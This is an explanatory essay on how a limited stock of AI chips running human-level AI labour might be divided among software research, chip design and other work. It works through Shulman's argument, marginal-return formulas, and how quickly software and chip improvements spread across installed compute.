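# Where AI labour would go first after human-level AI: software research, chip design, energy technology and management

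## The question and Shulman's answer

Human-level AI is AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including research, at a competitive cost. It does not need to control a body. A company that has such a system can copy it as freely as any other program, but each copy needs computer chips to run on, and chips running a copy that designs batteries cannot run one that handles insurance claims at the same time. Whoever owns the chips therefore has to decide which work the copies do first: AI research, designing better chips, developing energy technology, managing human workers, or taking over the ordinary paid work that people do now.

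The supply of AI chips is limited. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The AI chips built and running at a given time are the installed compute. It grows fast, but it cannot be expanded at short notice because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from a Washington security think tank. AI companies that run short already have to choose between limiting their customers' use, cutting research and training smaller models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar choice on a larger scale in 2025, as reported in TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge*. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might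 work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a shortage would force people to pick one. Altman was arguing for more data centres and did not say how to pick.

### The list and the ordering principle

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, answered this question in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that as AI systems get better at research, they can improve AI software and hardware, create new industrial technologies and new energy technology, manage robots, and manage human workers "as executives and coaches". AI software here means everything other than chips that makes AI better, such as training methods, data, model designs and ways of running models. Shulman said the AI systems end up "where the returns are highest",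 which at first means software.

The rule about returns predicts little by itself, since an owner can describe almost any choice afterwards as the one with the highest returns. Shulman gave a more specific reason for putting software first. He expected the sequence to begin with the uses that have "the lowest dependence on existing stocks", meaning accumulated equipment such as chips, cars and factories. Software research depends on the stock of chips but does not require replacing it, so the principle is to start with the uses that depend least on replacing existing stocks. A better training method can be used on chips already in data centres, whereas a new chip design, by Shulman's estimate, takes a few months to yield its first chips and does not improve the older ones.

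In the passage where Shulman gives the list, he puts only software and chip design in order. He extends the same reasoning to the physical work that would follow once software gains begin to run out. AI would first take over machines that it can already operate, such as cars and industrial robots. But only hundreds of thousands of robots are made each year, and hands would be the scarcest thing of all. An AI system could use human hands by directing an untrained worker through a smartphone and a headset. Shulman compares this reserve of hands to the chips already installed, because new software can put both to use immediately. Managing human workers comes last in his list, yet on his own principle it should come early. Car factories would then switch to making robots. Shulman estimated that the car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year, handles enough mass for a billion human-sized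 robots.

Later writers have drawn the same contrast. In a study of robot production for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière observe that developers can copy software almost instantly, while every robot must be built in a factory. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also put software ahead of hardware, arguing that a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately but must wait years for new factories and data centres. This agreement with Shulman is not wholly independent, because Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier built a model of accelerating AI progress that grew out of Shulman's work and on which Shulman advised.

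A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman estimated what this labour would be worth. An AI system that works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of skilled Americans earn, does close to a million dollars' worth of work. According to the programme's introduction, this would lead to a scramble to make chips and apply them to the most lucrative intellectual work, and the number of outstanding AI researchers would rise from 10,000 to 10 million or more. Although the wage figure is a guide to the value of the first such worker, it is a poor guide to the value of the ten-millionth. Shulman made a similar point about arithmetic in the same interview. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did in the days of human computers, but that arithmetic is not worth billions of times their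 wages.

### How chips and software make up AI labour

AI labour is the work AI systems do, measured by the number of human workers it could replace. The amount depends on the chips available and on how much work the software gets from each. Companies use those chips mainly for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to do work.

Suppose a company owns 1,000,000 chips and sets aside 400,000 of them for inference. If its software needs four chips to do the work of one skilled person, the company has the labour of 400,000 / 4 = 100,000 people. Its researchers then find a way to do the same work with two chips, which raises the labour to 200,000 people without any new chips. Economists of AI call this a rise in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. If the improvement helps training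 as much as inference, the company's effective compute doubles from the equivalent of 1,000,000 chips running the old software to 2,000,000.

Real improvements are usually smaller, but they accumulate. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that one of the company's models helped rewrite the software that serves its models to customers, cutting the cost of serving them by 20 per cent, so the same money pays for 25 per cent more work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. The cost of computing has never fallen that fast, so cheaper chips cannot be the whole explanation.

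With twice as many computers, a company could run twice as many copies of an AI system, but Shulman expected companies to use part of any gain to train larger models. A larger model that runs fewer times generally does better than a smaller one that runs many times, up to the point where the costs are equal. He pictured large models working as researchers and managers, with many smaller models as their tools. "A million AI researchers" therefore means AI that has the effect a million people would have, and Shulman called the literal picture of a million copies a lower bound.

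In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many workers OpenAI's existing chips would supply. It estimated that about 44 per cent of the company's computing power ran models, with the rest going to training and experiments, and that the models produced about 19 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. The number of workers this represents depends heavily on how many tokens one counts as a person's working day. Chan and colleagues later made a similar estimate, starting from about 10 trillion tokens a day.

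| Estimate for OpenAI | What stands for one person's work | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by speed of thought | 240,000 tokens a day, from 380 words a minute over eight hours | about 80 million |
| Epoch AI, by software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as the model GPT-5 would use for a day's work | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI, by comparison with the brain | 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second | about 100,000 |
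| Chan and colleagues, by AI research tasks | 500,000 tokens, as models used on tasks of up to eight hours | about 20 million |

Epoch AI combined its first two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Neither estimate means that OpenAI could fill millions of jobs now, because Epoch AI counts only tasks that the models can already do, and Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones. Even the low end of both ranges is far above the thousands of researchers the leading AI companies employ, which is why using this labour for AI research gets so much attention.

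### Why human level is not a sharp starting point

Shulman did not expect AI labour to take over research and other work from a single day. He thought the event to look for was the moment when AI contributes about as much to AI research as people do. A system that raises the productivity of AI researchers by 50 or 100 per cent helps them produce better AI, which then raises their productivity further. A fax machine that raises office productivity by 0.1 per cent starts no such feedback loop. Shulman took software progress to be doubling effective compute every eight months in 2023, and supposed that help from AI on this scale might shorten the doubling time to four months.

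A system can give that much help while it is still worse than a good researcher at large parts of the job. Copies are cheap, so a company can use thousands of weak ones in place of one person. It can have them answer the same question many times and take a majority vote, search through far more possibilities than a person could, or write exercises for training the next model. Shulman pointed out that OpenAI was never going to pay its staff to write a billion programming problems, but it could have AI systems write them.

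A system with no weakness relative to people would come much later in the process. Shulman estimated that one chip running such a system might do the work of 40 or more existing employees, because it could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a human working week, at the level of the best specialists. Chip factories were making tens of millions of advanced chips a year, so the research workforce would grow from tens of thousands of people to the equivalent of hundreds of millions. He therefore described human-level AI as "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", a term he used for rapid, accelerating AI progress that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI.

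Patel was not convinced. He argued that a research organisation moves only as fast as its slowest part, so if a handful of people like Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, supply the ideas that matter, automating everyone else's routine work will not speed it up much. Shulman saw much truth in this, and replied that the stronger such bottlenecks are, the more of the gain has to wait for full automation. But he expected large gains from intermediate systems too, since AI can do some useful tasks in quantities that no human staff would attempt. If he is right, AI companies will have been assigning AI labour to software for years before AI reaches human level, and will have used up some of the easier software gains by then.

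As of December 2026, AI is part of the way along this path. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June that AI still fell far short in the judgement needed to choose goals. According to Anthropic's August risk report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI assistance makes the company's research significantly faster but does not yet double its pace.

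That last result is compatible with a larger effect on researchers' productivity, because research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that the overall pace of research will double when AI makes each researcher about 3.5 times as productive. Shulman's test was whether AI has the same effect as doubling the number of people, so a company could pass it before its research moves twice as fast.

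### Arithmetic, evidence and forecast

Some of Shulman's answer is arithmetic. If one copy of an AI replaces one worker, twice the chips replace two, and so does software that needs half the chips. An improvement that exists only in new chips adds nothing to the old ones. His account of acceleration is also arithmetic, given his assumptions. He assumed that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the one before. If the AI workforce also doubles each time, each efficiency doubling takes between 1.25 / 2 and 1.35 / 2 as long as the last, or roughly two-thirds.

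The 25 to 35 per cent, on the other hand, is an empirical matter, as are the number of chips needed to replace a worker and the strength of the bottlenecks. The evidence on these is thin. Chan and colleagues note that better estimates of the returns to AI research require data on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, which only the companies have. Some of these data may become public. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs and how companies allocate their compute.

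Shulman's order of uses is a forecast that assumes AI will become able to do most research, software will still have room for large gains at that point, and chip owners will follow the highest returns. Someone who accepts the first two assumptions can still doubt the third, because returns differ between owners. A company may care most about this year's revenue and a government about military strength, and some writers expect ordinary paid work to take most of the AI labour from the start. Epoch AI has pointed out that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute, so the forecast is about what many separate owners would choose to do with their chips.

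## How a limited stock of AI labour is divided among uses

An owner who followed returns closely would seldom put every copy to work on software until some other use became better. Shulman's statement that AI labour goes where the returns are highest would imply this if taken literally, but the return to a use falls as labour enters it. The first thousand AI researchers in a field take the most promising problems, and the next thousand take what remains. The owner would therefore compare uses by their marginal return, the extra gain from assigning one more unit of labour, which can be low even when the average return is very high.

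### Equal returns at the margin

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall explained the rule with the example of a household's yarn. A housewife has a limited number of hanks to knit into socks and vests. If the last hank she used for vests would have done more good as socks, she has knitted too many vests. She has divided the yarn well when the last hank used for socks does as much good as the last hank used for vests.

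Suppose a company has put all its AI workers on software. The last thousand add $1 million a week to the company's value, while the first thousand in chip design would add $5 million. The company would gain $4 million a week by moving a thousand workers to chip design. As it moves more, the marginal return falls in chip design and rises in software, until the two are equal and the company gains nothing by moving more. Software may still have most of the workers at that point, but it would keep all of them only if its last thousand added more value than the first thousand would add anywhere else.

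Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so splitting labour between the two can raise it more than putting all the labour into one. If both start at 10 and each of ten units of labour can add one point to either, putting all ten into software gives 20 × 10 = 200, while putting five into each gives 15 × 15 = 225.

Marshall's housewife owns all the yarn, but AI chips have many owners, some with better projects than others. Marshall noted that trade deals with this, as when a family with too much wool exchanges some for a neighbour's wood. Chip owners can do the same by renting out their chips. If a company's best remaining project would earn $50 per chip-hour, the company earns more by renting the chip to someone who will pay $80. Renting evens out what owners earn per chip-hour, though that may differ from what society gains.

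### A formula for the shares

How much labour each use gets depends on how quickly its returns fall. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many dissimilar problems. Each doubling of the resources in such a field brings roughly the same further gain, because the problems vary enormously in difficulty and people solve the easiest ones first. One of his examples is medicine, where research spending grew exponentially while the United States approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace. He allowed that this pattern may have other causes as well.

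Under logarithmic returns, a use that has twice the labour has half the marginal return. If the gain from a use is a weight *w* times the logarithm of its labour *L*, its marginal return is *w*/*L*. For *w*/*L* to be equal everywhere, labour must be proportional to the weights, so each use's share is its own weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For research that improves AI, a simple weight is:

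weight = *r* × (share of the stock improved) × e<sup>−ρ × time lag</sup>

Here *r* is the returns to research, the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The share of the stock is the fraction of all AI chips that the improvement reaches. The time lag is the number of years between finding an improvement and putting it into use, and ρ is the rate at which a gain loses value with delay. At ρ = 1, a gain that arrives in a year is worth 37 per cent as much as the same gain today.

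The following example uses invented inputs. Software has an *r* of 1, reaches the whole stock and takes one month. Chip design has an *r* of 5, reaches half the stock and takes one year.

| ρ per year | Value today of a gain one year away | Weight of software | Weight of chip design | Software's share of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.98 | 2.05 | 32% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
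| 2 | 14% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 71% |

Only ρ differs between the rows, so impatience accounts for the whole difference between 32 and 71 per cent. An owner with no impatience would give software 29 per cent, because chip design's fivefold advantage in *r* outweighs software's twofold advantage in reach. Shulman's order therefore requires impatient owners or a smaller gap in *r*, in addition to the fact that new software runs on old chips. He told Patel that chips had historically gained four or five doublings for each doubling of labour, though probably somewhat fewer now. With an *r* of 2 for chip design, software would get 55 per cent even at ρ = 0.2.

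An investor who wants a return of about 20 per cent a year has a ρ of roughly 0.2. Competition can push ρ much higher. If a company expects a rival to make any improvement worthless after a year on average, with the same chance of this happening in any month, that risk alone adds 1 to ρ. If the average is six months, it adds 2. A close race between AI companies would therefore move labour from chips to software even if neither technology changed.

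Liu and Ma (2021) reach a similar result about patience in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*. They ask how a country should divide its research among technologies when discoveries in one field help later work in others, and they trace these links through more than 30 million patents. In their model, a more patient planner puts more research into fields that many others build on, such as semiconductors, and less into fields that benefit consumers soon. Their data come from human research, so they support the direction of the effect but not the percentages in the example.

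Impatience also moves some labour out of research and into production. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Restrepo, models an economy that divides its computing power between producing goods and doing science, which makes later production more efficient. If people value every doubling of consumption equally, the best long-run share for science is *rg* / (ρ + (1 + *r*)*g*), where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and ρ measures impatience. If, for illustration, *r* and *g* are both 1, that share is 45 per cent at ρ = 0.2 but only 25 per cent at ρ = 2. An impatient owner may therefore prefer software research to chip design, but prefer selling AI labour to both. Restrepo also finds that an economy whose scientific knowledge lags behind its research resources should at first give science more than its long-run share. However, his model takes the growth of computing power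 as given, so it omits the feedback from AI research to AI labour on which Shulman's argument depends.

The shares in the table also depend on the assumption of logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field and lower near its end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields, but output that grew with the square root of the number of contributors in young ones. The more slowly returns fall, the closer the division comes to giving all the labour to one use. If both uses in the example had square-root returns, which fall more slowly than logarithmic ones, each would get labour in proportion to the square of its weight, and software's share would run from 19 per cent at ρ = 0.2 to 86 per cent at ρ = 2.

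The formula makes two simplifications, which cause errors in opposite directions. First, it treats all research effort as new, although both fields have decades of past work. Suppose an owner has 100 units of labour to assign, and past effort amounts to 10 units in software and 40 in chip design. At ρ = 1, past and new effort combined should total 75 units in each field, so software gets 65 of the new units and chip design gets 35. This correction shrinks as AI labour comes to exceed all past human effort. Second, the formula multiplies the gain from chip design by the share of chips that have the new designs, which is accurate only for small gains. If new designs make half the chips 32 times better, which is five doublings, total computing power rises 16.5 times, or about four doublings, but the formula gives only two and a half.

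### What an hour of AI labour would cost

Shulman bases his estimate of what AI labour would earn on wages. He told Patel that a chip costing tens of thousands of dollars would repay its price "in a few weeks" if it could do work worth $100 an hour. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he put the price of an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, at about $30,000. At $100 an hour, the chip would earn that in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous work.

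The calculation assumes that one chip can replace one skilled worker. Shulman thought this reasonable because an H100 performs about as many operations a second as he estimates a human brain does. The chip has much less memory than a brain, so a large model would run across perhaps a thousand chips, many times faster than a brain. If it takes ten chips to replace one worker, the payback time rises to 3,000 hours, or about four months. The costs of electricity and buildings lengthen it further.

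Buyers who expect to recover their money in two weeks will bid against one another and push up the price of chips. With earnings of $876,000 a year from a chip, a buyer could pay 29 times the 2024 price and still recover it in one year, ignoring running costs.

Shulman argued that this margin would pay for a very fast expansion of chip production. TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. Manufacturers normally recover the cost of a factory over many years. To recover it all in one year, TSMC would have needed at most two and a half times its 2022 revenue, which buyers could easily afford by Shulman's figures. He therefore expected companies to choose equipment they could build quickly, even if it was less efficient over ten years.

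The hourly price of AI labour depends on the least valuable work it does. In Shulman's 2024 account, while computing power is scarce, AI goes first to jobs that pay $100 or even $1,000 an hour, such as management, medicine, engineering and AI research. It takes on work that earns a person $10 an hour only when there are enough chips. Once the last hour sold is worth $10, competition brings the price down to about $10 for every buyer, even one who gets $1,000 of value from the hour. A $30,000 chip then takes ten times as long to earn back its price as it did when AI labour sold for $100 an hour.

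Restrepo finds a similar path in his model, where the price of computing power is what it could earn in its best alternative use. If chips are the scarce factor, this price falls smoothly as they accumulate and settles above zero. If chips are plentiful and progress is limited by software, the price can jump when AI becomes able to do a new kind of work, because the same chips then have another valuable use. Human-level AI could raise the price of chips in this way, even as it made skilled work cheaper.

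Falling marginal returns also limit how much labour is worth using for research. Suppose that 10,000 people work in AI research and that the last of them adds $1,000 an hour, about what Shulman said new researchers at OpenAI earn. With logarithmic returns, the last of 100,000 researchers adds $100 an hour and the last of 10 million adds $1. Well before then, owners would earn more by selling the labour to law firms. Research on the scale Shulman imagines makes sense only if each doubling of AI's efficiency becomes far more valuable than it is now. That may well happen, because a doubling adds as much work as AI already does. If AI does a trillion dollars' worth of work, a doubling adds another trillion. To keep the last of 10 million researchers worth $100 an hour, the value of a doubling would have to rise a hundredfold.

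### Different owners and uncertain returns

A formula with one value of ρ describes the choices of one owner. A company that expects rivals to overtake it within six months and a government that plans decades ahead would use different values of ρ, so they could divide their AI labour in opposite ways even if they agreed on the facts about software and chips and on what counts as a gain.

Owners do not know the returns in advance either. Marshall dealt with uncertainty and delay by making a separate deduction for each. For example, a pleasure that would be worth ten shillings now might be a year away and have a three-in-four chance of happening. If the delay reduces its value by 20 per cent, it is worth 3/4 × 80/100 × 10 = 6 shillings. In the same way, an owner can multiply the weight of each use by the chance that it works. If there is an even chance that software has already run out of large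 improvements, software's share in the example at ρ = 1 falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

That calculation treats the decision as final, but AI labour is easier to redirect than human labour because a system that can do many kinds of work does not need years of retraining. The owner can start by assigning a large share to software, watch how quickly it improves, and move copies to other work if progress stalls. Chip factories are much harder to redirect, so a mistake there does more harm.

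### Uses that need each other

The formula adds up the gains from separate uses, but the gain from one use often depends on how much the owner already has from another. Extra AI researchers achieve little without chips to run their experiments on, and extra chips achieve little without electricity.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research within a single field as a set of tasks that all contribute to the result, so slow progress on some holds back the rest. The strength of these bottlenecks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is 0.5 and AI becomes unlimited and free at half the tasks, a laboratory with a fixed budget speeds up only fourfold compared with one where people do everything. At nine-tenths of the tasks, it speeds up a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last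 tasks that AI learns to do.

In Jones's model, the laboratory responds to better AI by spending a larger share of its budget on the tasks that AI still cannot do. Similarly, if an owner of chips has AI researchers who are short of computing power for experiments, it gains by running fewer researchers and using the freed chips for experiments. The best division still equalises marginal returns across uses, but the owner cannot work out a weight for each use separately, because moving chips to one use changes the returns to the others.

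### Large models and small ones

The owner has to divide time on chips, and some work needs far less of it than other work. Shulman expected large models to use small ones as tools. He told Patel that it would be wasteful to use a giant model for a task that a model one hundredth the size could do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that for some tasks a model might need only a thousandth of the computation of a human brain.

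Wages show which jobs AI would take up first only where AI needs about the same computing power for each. Suppose that an hour of a lawyer's work is worth $100 and takes one chip for an hour, while an hour of simple clerical work is worth $10 and takes a small model a hundredth of that chip time. The clerical work earns $1,000 per chip-hour, ten times as much as the legal work. Shulman made the same qualification, saying that AI would take up early the tasks at which it has a very large advantage over people, as computers did with arithmetic. His other example was pictures, which people can imagine but cannot produce directly, and which models much smaller than a human brain can make with little computing power.

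## Why a software improvement reaches chips already installed

The example of dividing labour between software and chip design assumed that better software improves every chip and that a new chip design improves half of them. The real shares depend on how fast companies add chips and on which chips a developer can update.

Economists call an improvement embodied if it exists only in newly built equipment, and disembodied if it also raises the output of equipment already in use. Robert Solow added embodied progress to growth theory in *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960), where each machine keeps the technology of the year it was made. A faster loom is an embodied improvement because a mill has to buy the loom to get it, while a better shift schedule is disembodied because it works with the looms the mill already has.

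In these terms, a new chip design is embodied and most AI software is disembodied. A software improvement therefore makes a company's existing cloud compute "suddenly more potent", as Shulman told Patel.

An embodied improvement takes effect later, because it requires new equipment, but it may still contribute more in the long run. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997), attributed about 60 per cent of postwar growth in American output per hour to better equipment.

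### The arithmetic of a growing stock

Software that lets every chip do twice as much work doubles a company's capacity once the company installs it. If researchers instead design a chip twice as good as the one factories would otherwise have delivered, capacity hardly changes when the first chips arrive, then rises as new chips come to outnumber old ones.

Let installed compute grow at a continuous rate *g*, and let *s* be the number of years since deliveries of the new design began. The chips delivered before then make up a fraction e<sup>−gs</sup> of the stock and do the same work as before. The rest do twice what they would have done. Compared with a world without the new design, capacity is multiplied by:

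e<sup>−gs</sup> × 1 + (1 − e<sup>−gs</sup>) × 2 = 2 − e<sup>−gs</sup>

If the stock grows by 10 per cent a year, the old chips still make up 91 per cent of it (1/1.1) after one year, and the multiple is about 1.09. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, they make up 38 per cent (1/2.6), and the multiple is about 1.62. The new chips make up half the stock after more than seven years in the slow case and after nearly nine months in the fast one.

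The formula assumes that nobody scraps old chips and that every factory switches to the new design on the same day. A gradual switch would lower the multiple. Scrapping would raise it, and a company short of electricity might scrap chips early to free up power for better ones.

The formula also counts time from the first delivery, which Shulman put at a few months after the design is finished. In the table below, the first new chips arrive six months after the discovery and the software takes three months to install.

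| Months since the discovery | Software | Chip design, stock growing 10% a year | Chip design, stock growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 24 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.76 |
| 36 | 2.00 | 1.21 | 1.91 |

If the stock of chips grows slowly, software supplies about 60 times as much total extra work as the chip design in the first year, and over nine times as much over the first three years. If the stock grows fast, software supplies six times as much in the first year but only about a third more over three years. Fast growth removes most of software's advantage for an owner who can wait three years. But software still supplies extra labour in the months before the first new chips are delivered, and that labour can go into research.

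### How fast the stock is growing

The fast case is close to what has happened recently. The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown somewhat more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, the whole stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

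In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Li reported that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models on long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes mainly from the chips rather than from software progress.

Epoch AI measures compute capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is a poor guide to inference because a chip producing text often has to wait for data from its memory or from other chips. For the inference figure, Li combined chip sales with a new index, introduced in Li's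 *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which also counts memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI built the index to capture differences between chips that raw speed misses (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Li's comparison is thus evidence of a large embodied improvement. If no chips left service, the year's deliveries added 1.6 times the original compute capacity and 3.6 times the original inference capacity. For each unit of compute, the new chips were therefore 3.6/1.6 = 2.25 times as good at agentic inference as the old stock. By the end of the year they made up 62 per cent of all compute, so a gain slightly larger than the doubling in the example had reached most of the stock. These figures exclude the time chip companies spent designing and testing the chips before the first sale.

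Chips also take time to come into use after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. If the delay is one quarter, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running at that point. If it is two quarters, only 12 million were.

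The stock of chips may also grow more slowly in future. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at the recent pace unless AI greatly accelerates the whole economy. If the stock grew by only 30 per cent a year, a chip design twice as good would raise capacity by 23 per cent after a year of deliveries, compared with 62 per cent in the fast case. Software's advantage in reaching more chips would then be much larger than it is today. But an AI boom on the scale Shulman describes would pay for many more factories, so new chips might still spread quickly.

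### How quickly different software spreads

Software improvements also take time to reach the chips, and the delay depends on what has to change. Faster code and better scheduling spread soonest because the model stays the same. A company can often test the new program and install it on its machines within days.

In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues list several such techniques. With continuous batching, a chip serving many users starts a new request as soon as an old one finishes, instead of waiting for the whole group. With speculative sampling, a small model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time. Paged attention stores the model's working memory of a text in small blocks, so less of the chip's memory goes unused. The total gain from these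 techniques is hard to measure because companies rarely publish how efficiently they run their models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore look at the prices of openly available models, which should follow costs if the companies selling access to them compete.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) produced some improvements that work on existing hardware and others that have to be built into new hardware. Its language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One improvement of the first kind was a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that Google had AI chips equivalent to roughly 4 million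 H100s in operation at the end of 2025. If the same percentage applied to those chips, the rule would provide as much computing power as about 28,000 more H100s, without Google having to buy or install them.

AlphaEvolve also made one of the routines used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut total training time by only 1 per cent, because the routine accounted for roughly a twentieth of the work. A third improvement was a simpler arithmetic circuit for a future version of Google's own AI chip. Unlike the other two, it could reach only chips that Google had yet to make.

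Changes to post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text, spread more slowly than new code because the company has to train the model again and test it. The model keeps most of what it has already learned, though. Fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, can take days.

Among software improvements, new methods for the main training run take longest to reach installed chips, because the company has to train a new model first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about three months as the time needed to train a new leading model. Post-training takes much less time. Factories need many months to adopt a new chip technology and produce a stock of chips.

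Forethought expects a company in a hurry to put AI labour first where delays are shortest, in post-training and similar changes, then into new training methods, and then into chip designs that existing factories can make without new equipment. This applies Shulman's principle within software as well as between software and chips. Forethought adds that software could drive the vast majority of AI progress even if AI automated chip research at the same time, because software research produces better AI researchers sooner.

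Some software improvements help only part of the installed stock of chips. A technique that saves work by rounding numbers to 8 bits does little for older chips that have no circuits for 8-bit arithmetic, and a model may be too large for an older machine's memory. Such improvements are partly embodied, because they depend on particular hardware.

### Retraining as a limit on acceleration

The three months needed for retraining matter more as progress speeds up. In Shulman's model, each doubling of software efficiency takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes eight months, the next three take 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. By then a doubling is faster than retraining, so a company that relied on new models would have to put the results of several doublings into each one.

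Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that earlier models of an intelligence explosion neglected the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Many of those models use the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *A* is the AI's capability. When *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if the generation time stays fixed, however quickly the improvements grow.

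Suppose a company trains a new model every three months and each brings a larger gain than the last. Progress can then be faster than exponential, but only four new models arrive each year, so the gain by any given date is finite. If instead each round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, and an unlimited number fit into six months. Ord does not expect anything real to reach infinity. The argument concerns how long equations with accelerating growth can describe progress well, and Ord expects the acceleration to end when developers can no longer shorten the rounds.

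Whether retraining imposes a hard limit depends on why it takes months. The amount of computing does not seem to be the main reason. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, relays a statement that most of the models Anthropic released during the year were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Even at 40 per cent of that speed, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do this much computing in about two and a half days. In practice, a company gives one run only some of its chips. Each training step must also wait for the previous one, which limits how much adding chips can shorten the run.

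A company could shorten the delay in other ways. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given model, the company can train an equally good model in about half the time, though companies have usually preferred to train a better one. The company can also rely more on code and post-training, which do not need a new model. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum for AI progress at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling every day or so. At that speed, about 90 doublings would occur during a three-month training run, so progress that fast would require much shorter training runs or improvements that don't need one.

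Companies and governments can also lengthen the delay. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve later ones. With three months of training, this would raise the generation time to five or six months. The wait would not apply to ordinary paid work, so it would reduce software research's advantage over selling AI labour.

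### The chips a developer has access to

Shulman said that better software can update all the chips "that you have access to". A company that keeps its discovery secret can use it only on chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the five largest American developers had at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure for the chips in operation worldwide, assuming new chips take three months to install.

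| Developer | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of chips in operation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 4% |

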